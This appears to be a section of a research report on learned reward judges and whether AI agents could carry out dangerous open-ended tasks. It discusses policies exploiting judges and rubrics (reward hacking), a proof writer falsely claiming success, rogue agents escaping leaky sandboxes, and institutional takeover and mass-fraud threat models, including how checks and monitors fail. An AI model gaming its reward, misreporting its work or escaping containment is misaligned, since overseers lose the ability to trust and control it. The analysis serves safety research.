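In experiments that treated a 70-billion-parameter model's scores as the truth, the best true score grew roughly with √(log M). Log M fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

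Other work questions whether a more accurate judge is more useful for training. In most of its cases, *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests whether judges can pick one good answer out of four. Its scores predict well how useful a reward model is for best-of-n sampling, but high scores are necessary but not sufficient for good results in reinforcement learning.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a sharper conflict in creative writing between a judge's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. They trained one set of judges to reason before choosing between two stories and another to answer at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test at every size. But in seven of eight comparisons, the policy trained with the judge that answered at once reached a higher peak. The average difference was 126 Elo points, enough to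 win about two-thirds of comparisons. In another test, a judge saved after 250 of its 300 training steps produced a better policy than the finished judge, even though it was less accurate (79% versus 82%).

The reference was again a model, trained on Reddit votes. Like the judges that did well, it answered without reasoning, so it may have shared their preferences. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare some of the stories, it preferred those from policies trained with these judges in only 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a policy trained with such a judge began with the same line. The reference model still rated them highly, but human readers would probably have tired of the repetition.

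The study also found that a judge larger than the policy could still improve the results. With reasoning judges, the largest policy peaked after about 130 training steps and then declined, while a policy half its size peaked around step 320. Gao and colleagues found that their larger policy peaked at about the same distance as the smaller one, but distance and training steps are different measures, so the findings may not conflict.

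### A learned judge for mathematical proofs

Mathematics provides the best evidence so far that a learned judge can support a lot of training. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained one language model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and another to check them. The usual reward for a correct final answer doesn't work for proofs, which may have no numerical answer. Earlier models, when used as checkers, often accepted proofs with obvious flaws.

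Shao and colleagues had an existing model write proofs for 17,503 competition problems. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for minor errors or gaps, and 0 for fatal errors. The verifier learned to list a proof's problems and then score it. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ was its score and s was the mathematicians'.

The verifier can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invents the errors it lists. The researchers therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's reports and trained a "meta-verifier" to do the same, checking whether the listed errors exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so inventing errors lowered the reward. The average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores. However, the meta-verifier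 gave those grades, so they are weaker evidence than a fresh review by mathematicians would be.

The proof writer then trained on the verifier's scores. It also had to assess its own proof, because it tended to claim success even when the verifier easily found flaws. If its output has the right format, its reward is

0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m,

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the writer's score for its own proof, and m is the grade for its self-assessment. A writer that submits a worthless proof and calls it perfect gets 0, but one that admits the proof is worthless and explains why can get 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1.

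As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check any errors it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no run found a genuine error, the proof received a 1. They sent unclear cases to mathematicians or discarded them. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

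Repeated checking works well if each run has an independent chance of finding the error. Even if that chance is only 20%, 64 runs would all miss the error less than one time in a million. But copies of the same model may all overlook the same kind of error. The process would then label the bad proof as correct and train the next verifier to accept it.

For the hardest problems, the system kept a pool of proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best, for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also solved four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The proofs for all the fully solved problems had passed all 64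 checks, and on the other problems the system usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs.

These results are strong evidence because people graded the proofs, although the graders worked with the developers and the three competitions had only 24 problems in total. A separate comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is much weaker evidence because it used DeepSeek's own verifier to score the proofs, and a policy trained against a verifier has an advantage when the same verifier is used to test it.

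The learned verifier covers more mathematics than a formal checker such as Lean because nobody has to translate the problem or the proof into a formal language. It can also tell a small gap from a fatal error. But Lean, apart from bugs, rejects an invalid proof no matter how long a policy has trained to get it accepted. The learned verifier has no such guarantee, so its verdicts become less trustworthy as the search for proofs it will accept gets longer.

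### Rubrics as rewards in medicine and science

Rubrics extend this kind of training to fields where experts can say what a good answer contains but can't write a program to recognise one. HealthBench, for instance, has rubrics from experts for about 5,000 health questions. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses 4,000 of them for training, with a language model as the grader, and keeps the rest for testing.

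A policy's rubric scores can rise while its answers get worse. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy on medical questions using one judge's rubric scores and evaluated it with a stronger judge on a separate, harder set. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31% after about 240 steps and then began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

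Better grading fixes only part of this problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates a grader's mistakes from weaknesses in the rubric. Even with stronger graders, training made answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, and their overall quality fell. An answer can meet many criteria just by mentioning something, so a policy can earn points by mentioning as much as possible. In the fever example, an answer could ask the baby's age and list every warning sign, but also include a false claim that no criterion covers.

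In both studies, models rather than doctors judged the final answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* calibrated its panel of models against medical and scientific experts, which makes the decline more credible, but the panel might make some of the same mistakes as the graders. Mathematicians read DeepSeek's final proofs. The equivalent test for medical rubrics would have doctors compare answers from before and after training without knowing which was which.

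### How developers detect and reduce judge errors

Judges used as rewards have sometimes given high scores to worthless answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that progress can stop or collapse when a judge wrongly accepts bad answers in a way the policy can exploit, while wrongly rejecting good answers tends to slow training down.

Developers can look for such errors before training by running a judge on test inputs designed to expose them, but this finds only the kinds of error that someone thought to test for.

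During training, developers can score a sample of answers with a stronger judge that the policy never trains against. A widening gap between the two judges' scores is a warning, and the peak in the stronger judge's scores shows when to stop. In the medical run, that would have been around step 240. This works only while the stronger judge remains independent. If developers use it to choose among hundreds of training runs, they start to select for its errors as well. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also proposes a warning sign that needs no grader, the "self-internalization gap". This measure tracked the reference panel's judgments of quality and helped to show when training had stopped improving the policy.

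A penalty for moving away from the original policy is a common precaution. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked much like stopping early, because it did not improve the true score at a given distance from that policy. They expected more from collecting new human labels and retraining the reward model as the policy changed. Splitting the training into k rounds adds βd log k to the final true score if α and β stay the same in each round.

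Combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation but doesn't remove it, according to the survey. Even judges from different companies share some errors, so a policy can exploit all the judges at once.

Another approach gives the judge less to decide. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) checks criteria with ordinary programs where possible. For each remaining criterion, the judge sees only the relevant evidence, so a confident introduction, for example, can't affect the verdict on a dosage. The method also keeps the criteria distinct when combining their scores, and handles serious faults such as endless repetition separately. *Rubric Dropout* tests leaving out about 30% or 50% of the rubric during training, which might help because a policy can't rely on exploiting a criterion that is often missing.

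### When checking is easier than producing

A judge is most useful when it can recognise an answer that the policy rarely produces. For example, finding a Hamiltonian cycle (a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start) can take a very long search, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proved that a language model can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones without becoming much more likely to produce right ones, and illustrated this on Hamiltonian cycles with a small model.

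*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any verifier can be turned into a generator by trying candidates until one passes. The extra difficulty of generating over verifying therefore comes from the search. The paper argues informally that this difference is especially large in creative work, because a writer has to find something both good and new, while a reader only has to recognise it. But a reader's judgement is approximate, so selecting stories with a judge raises their expected quality without guaranteeing that any particular story is good.

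Checking has less of an advantage over answering when the questions are factual. To check whether a battle took place in 1643, a judge without access to sources must have learned the date, in which case it could have answered the question itself. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one study that found no advantage for checking on a set of factual questions, and another that documents tasks on which models are better at producing answers than at checking them. It suggests that the first result may have arisen because the model had already learned those facts well, so the advantage may exist for facts that a model has only partly learned.

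Giving the judge a source or a reference answer changes the task. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), where human raters could see the reference answer, a judge's verdicts matched theirs on 93% of 300 answers. But someone has to produce the reference answer first, so this method works only for training on questions people have already solved.

Proofs fall between routes and facts in how easy they are to check. Everything a checker needs is on the page, but a single false step can be hard to spot among hundreds of true ones. Before special training, DeepSeek's models were not usefully better at checking proofs than at writing them. Shao and colleagues used expert labels to give checking an advantage, then maintained it by using more computation for checking as the writer improved. They also found that confirming a reported error is easier than finding one, which is why the meta-verifier could take over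 from human labellers. This does not help with medical advice when the error is in a prediction about the patient, because the evidence needed to confirm the error may not exist until after the treatment.

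## Whether learned checks reach dangerous open-ended tasks

Medical advice and a plan to take over an institution are both hard to judge because whether they work depends on what happens afterwards. The argument that AI agents will be unreliable at dangerous open-ended tasks relies on this difficulty. Its first premise is that agents plan reliably only where a verifier checks their plans, and the best test of that premise so far comes from experiments on persuasion.

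### Persuasion without a sound verifier

No program can tell in advance whether a message will change someone's mind. Even so, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems persuaded people better than experts did. Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of people shifted these ratings, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI shifted them:

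| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had each reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had been coached on its methods. In a separate study, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21p, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7p.

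The researchers used commercial models and prepared them for the policy debates only with a prompt that told them to provide information. The prompt came from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which had compared eight strategies in conversations with tens of thousands of people and found the information prompt 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade. That experiment checked the average effect of a general strategy, but nothing checked each message before the AI sent it.

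The developers' own training may also have made models more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently after pretraining, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. The developer hasn't published its methods. If it rewarded answers that people or judges liked, that check may have made the model more persuasive even though it didn't measure persuasiveness.

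The 2025 study also tested a learned judge. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models but only 0.6 points to that of commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' replies varied less. In the open models, it also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. A learned check can therefore improve an agent's performance in a social task while reducing accuracy, which this judge did not measure. But choosing among a dozen or so replies is mild optimisation, so the result doesn't show whether the judge's predictions would stay reliable if a policy were trained against it for long.

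These findings count against the first premise if it requires a sound verifier or a check on every plan. They are compatible with the weaker premise that an agent needs useful feedback from somewhere. That premise is much less reassuring, because an agent that deals with people gets feedback from their reactions.

Whether the AI is persuasive enough depends on the plan. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. A campaign that only has to move the average opinion could do well at that rate. A plan that needed five particular opponents to change their minds would succeed about 2.5% of the time, if each had an independent 48% chance of doing so.

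### A laboratory trial with no clear benefit

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested AI assistance with physical work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model a sensitive virology procedure. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading language models with their safety classifiers switched off.

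In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the control group. So few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. When the researchers later combined all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

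The tasks had clear success criteria, and participants could try each one as often as they liked, so this result is not good evidence that AI fails where verifiers are missing. A lack of hands-on skill was probably a larger obstacle, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The models also often gave wrong details for one of the tasks. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of how much current ones would help.

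Neither study shows whether an AI agent could carry out a long, dangerous task by itself. The persuasion experiments used single conversations with paid volunteers, who had no particular reason to resist and did not know whether they were talking to an AI. The laboratory trial measured how much AI helped novices. Neither study required an agent to make a months-long plan and carry it out while other people tried to stop it.

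### What a check on such a task would need

A learned check for a long task among people and institutions would first need examples. The persuasion judge had tens of thousands, and weather models learn from decades of global records. Takeovers of institutions are rare, and each involves different people, laws and technology. Even if a check was right on all 30 past cases used to test it, its error rate on similar cases could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence, and a new plan might not resemble any of the 30.

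Records of some activities are also biased. Undiscovered frauds are missing from the data, so a model would learn mainly from frauds that eventually failed. It might then underestimate how often fraud succeeds, just as a robot's world model trained mostly on successful grasps overestimates how often grasps succeed. More records of the same kind would not remove either bias.

Training a judge requires an outcome that can be observed soon enough to learn from. In the persuasion experiments, the researchers could measure a change of opinion within minutes, but this immediate change was a poor guide to lasting change. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again, mostly about ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A judge trained on immediate reactions would therefore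 reward changes that mostly disappear. Training it on lasting change would mean waiting months for each round of data.

A world model's errors can also add up over a long campaign. If a plan depends on 200 exchanges with other people, and the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each one, the predicted chance of success could in the worst case be wrong by 87 percentage points. An agent can avoid long rollouts by predicting one exchange at a time, as WebDreamer did with clicks on websites. This works less well when a mistake can't be undone, for example when it alerts an investigator.

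Finally, other people adapt. The usual theory assumes fixed transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), but if a bank changes its procedures after a fraud, the same action no longer has the same effect. One could treat the bank's knowledge as part of the state, but an outsider's recordings would seldom show it. The bank's changes make the model's data out of date, and the optimiser also searches for plans that the model scores too highly.

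The persuasion study includes a small test of adaptation. Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could have been chance. But these debaters were competing with the AI to persuade others. Training the volunteers to resist the AI would be a more relevant test of whether potential victims can adapt, and the study did not do this.

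These requirements separate tasks that people often group together. Mass fraud involves many short attempts with quick outcomes, so an agent could learn from experience, at least until its targets changed their defences. A takeover of an institution involves few attempts, slow outcomes and determined opponents. The premise that dangerous open-ended tasks have no verifier that is both sound and easy to run is therefore much more plausible for takeovers than for mass fraud. The premise also doesn't apply to the parts of a larger plan that have good checks of their own, such as writing working software.

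### Disagreements about what agents lack

Yann LeCun left Meta to build world models at his company AMI Labs. In a Paris lecture in September 2026, he called language models very limited and "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”*, 2026). Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, also reports that he considers large language models a dead end. LeCun's alternative, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), builds an internal representation of its surroundings and aims to anticipate how they will change.

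LeCun also rejects warnings about catastrophe and has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blames recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). A leaky sandbox can explain how an agent got out, but not what it could do next. The argument that language models are harmless because they lack world models would also become less reassuring if his own company succeeded in building good ones.

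Kambhampati thinks that language models can't plan alone and proposes pairing them with external verifiers. His view allows for capable agents wherever someone supplies good checks, including during training. The main question for dangerous tasks is therefore who could supply such checks, and his experiments on block-stacking and travel planning don't answer it.

Google DeepMind researchers are developing generated worlds for training agents, through projects including Genie and Dreamer. Dreamer 4 improved skills that take seconds, but evidence is missing for tasks that involve other people. An agent that practised negotiation in a generated world might learn how the model's simulated people behave, but real people may behave differently.

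An agent might also learn from real feedback instead of a simulator. The judge of persuasion learned this way, from conversations with real people. This avoids simulator errors, but the feedback may still measure the wrong thing. Learning from real feedback is practical for sales or fundraising, where each attempt costs little and a failure rarely spoils the next one. It doesn't work for a task that can be tried only once, because the feedback arrives after the only attempt.

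### A safety proposal that needs the same ingredient

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes making AI safe by combining a world model with a safety specification, which defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier, which checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The result is a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

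Critics object that the guarantee applies only to the world model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, cites the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers could verify parts of its software but not the physical landing. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich maintains that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because that would require a perfect account of what one doesn't know.

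*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the model can be conservative instead of exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a machine will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact temperature. Suppose R is the set of outcomes a plan could really have, and M is the set the model predicts are possible. If M includes everything in R, and nothing in M is harmful, then the plan is safe. However, the verifier will reject some safe plans because M also contains harmful outcomes that could never happen.

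The same reply proposes checking only a short way ahead. In one design, an advanced controller runs the system while a simpler, more cautious one stands by. The verifier only has to show that the simpler controller could still bring the system back to safety after the next couple of steps, rather than that the advanced controller will always be safe. A monitor can also compare observations with the model's predictions and switch controllers when they differ.

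This is a good answer for an electricity grid, where engineers understand the physics and can often return the system to a safe state, but a weak one for open-ended dealings with people. A cautious model of a person would have to allow for lying, panic and changes of mind, so nearly every plan would have some harmful outcome in M. A sound verifier would therefore reject almost everything. A backup controller would also be less useful, because it cannot make someone forget a message they have read.

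*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* largely accepts this limit. It says the approach suits fields with a solid scientific understanding, is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out over large numbers, and is unpromising for chatbots. A reader's comment on Dickson's post argues that the basic laws of physics are fully understood and that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. Such design helps with machines, but nobody can redesign a parliament or a market to be verifiable by a program.

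### The present state of Safeguarded AI

The largest test of these ideas in this report is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. It began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. The hope was that powerful AI would then be deployed only through "gatekeepers", systems that verify its outputs before they take effect.

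In May 2026, the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, published a revised plan. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and that AI has advanced faster than expected. ARIA cancelled a planned research area on specialised machine learning and moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned funding round for systems that combine software with physical processes, though existing projects continue.

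ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now puts cybersecurity first. Its page lists eight new projects, sharing £22 million, that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. ARIA is accepting further applications each quarter. Energy, transport and medical devices are later goals, and the programme is due to end in 2027.

The programme has thus moved towards software, which is the easiest kind of system to model because it already consists of written rules. This move fits the critics' view but is weak evidence for it, because ARIA attributes the move to the speed of AI progress, the urgency of cyber threats and the chance of quicker results, and has not given up on physical systems.

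### Too weak to certify safety, but useful to an agent

A check has to be far more accurate to certify safety than to help an agent succeed. Suppose a learned check accepts 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. If one in ten of an agent's plans would work, carrying out only the plans the check accepts raises the agent's success rate from 10% to 33%.

Suppose an operator uses a check with the same error rates to screen out dangerous plans, and 1% of plans are dangerous. About one in 450 accepted plans would still be dangerous. An operator who carried out 1,000 accepted plans a year could expect about two accidents. That might be tolerable for a warehouse robot, but not for a system whose accidents could kill thousands of people.

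Showing that an agent is safe can also take far more trials than showing that it has improved. A few dozen trials would usually reveal that its success rate had tripled. Showing with 95% confidence that its accident rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without an accident, and those trials must resemble future use. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions alone don't establish safety, because errors elsewhere in the system can still lead to unsafe decisions.

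Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, using three extra springs to approximate the contact between the ball and the soft rubber bat. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but it has no certified limit on its error.

Work on safety can also make agents more capable. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that support both efficient planning and formal guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, says AI companies could use its open-source tools to train their next models in formal reasoning. He welcomes this because a proof checker is much harder to fool than a test suite and better-trained models would make better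 use of the tools. The skills would mainly concern software and mathematics, so the tools would not necessarily help an agent deceive people.

The asymmetry weakens the inference that an unreliable agent is safe. An agent that succeeds at a harmful task only 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. If a learned check raised its success rate to 10%, it would reach the same chance in about 24 attempts. Real attempts are seldom independent, because a failure may alert the people who could prevent the next one. Unreliability therefore protects most against tasks where failures are visible and defenders respond quickly, and least against tasks where an agent can fail many times unnoticed.
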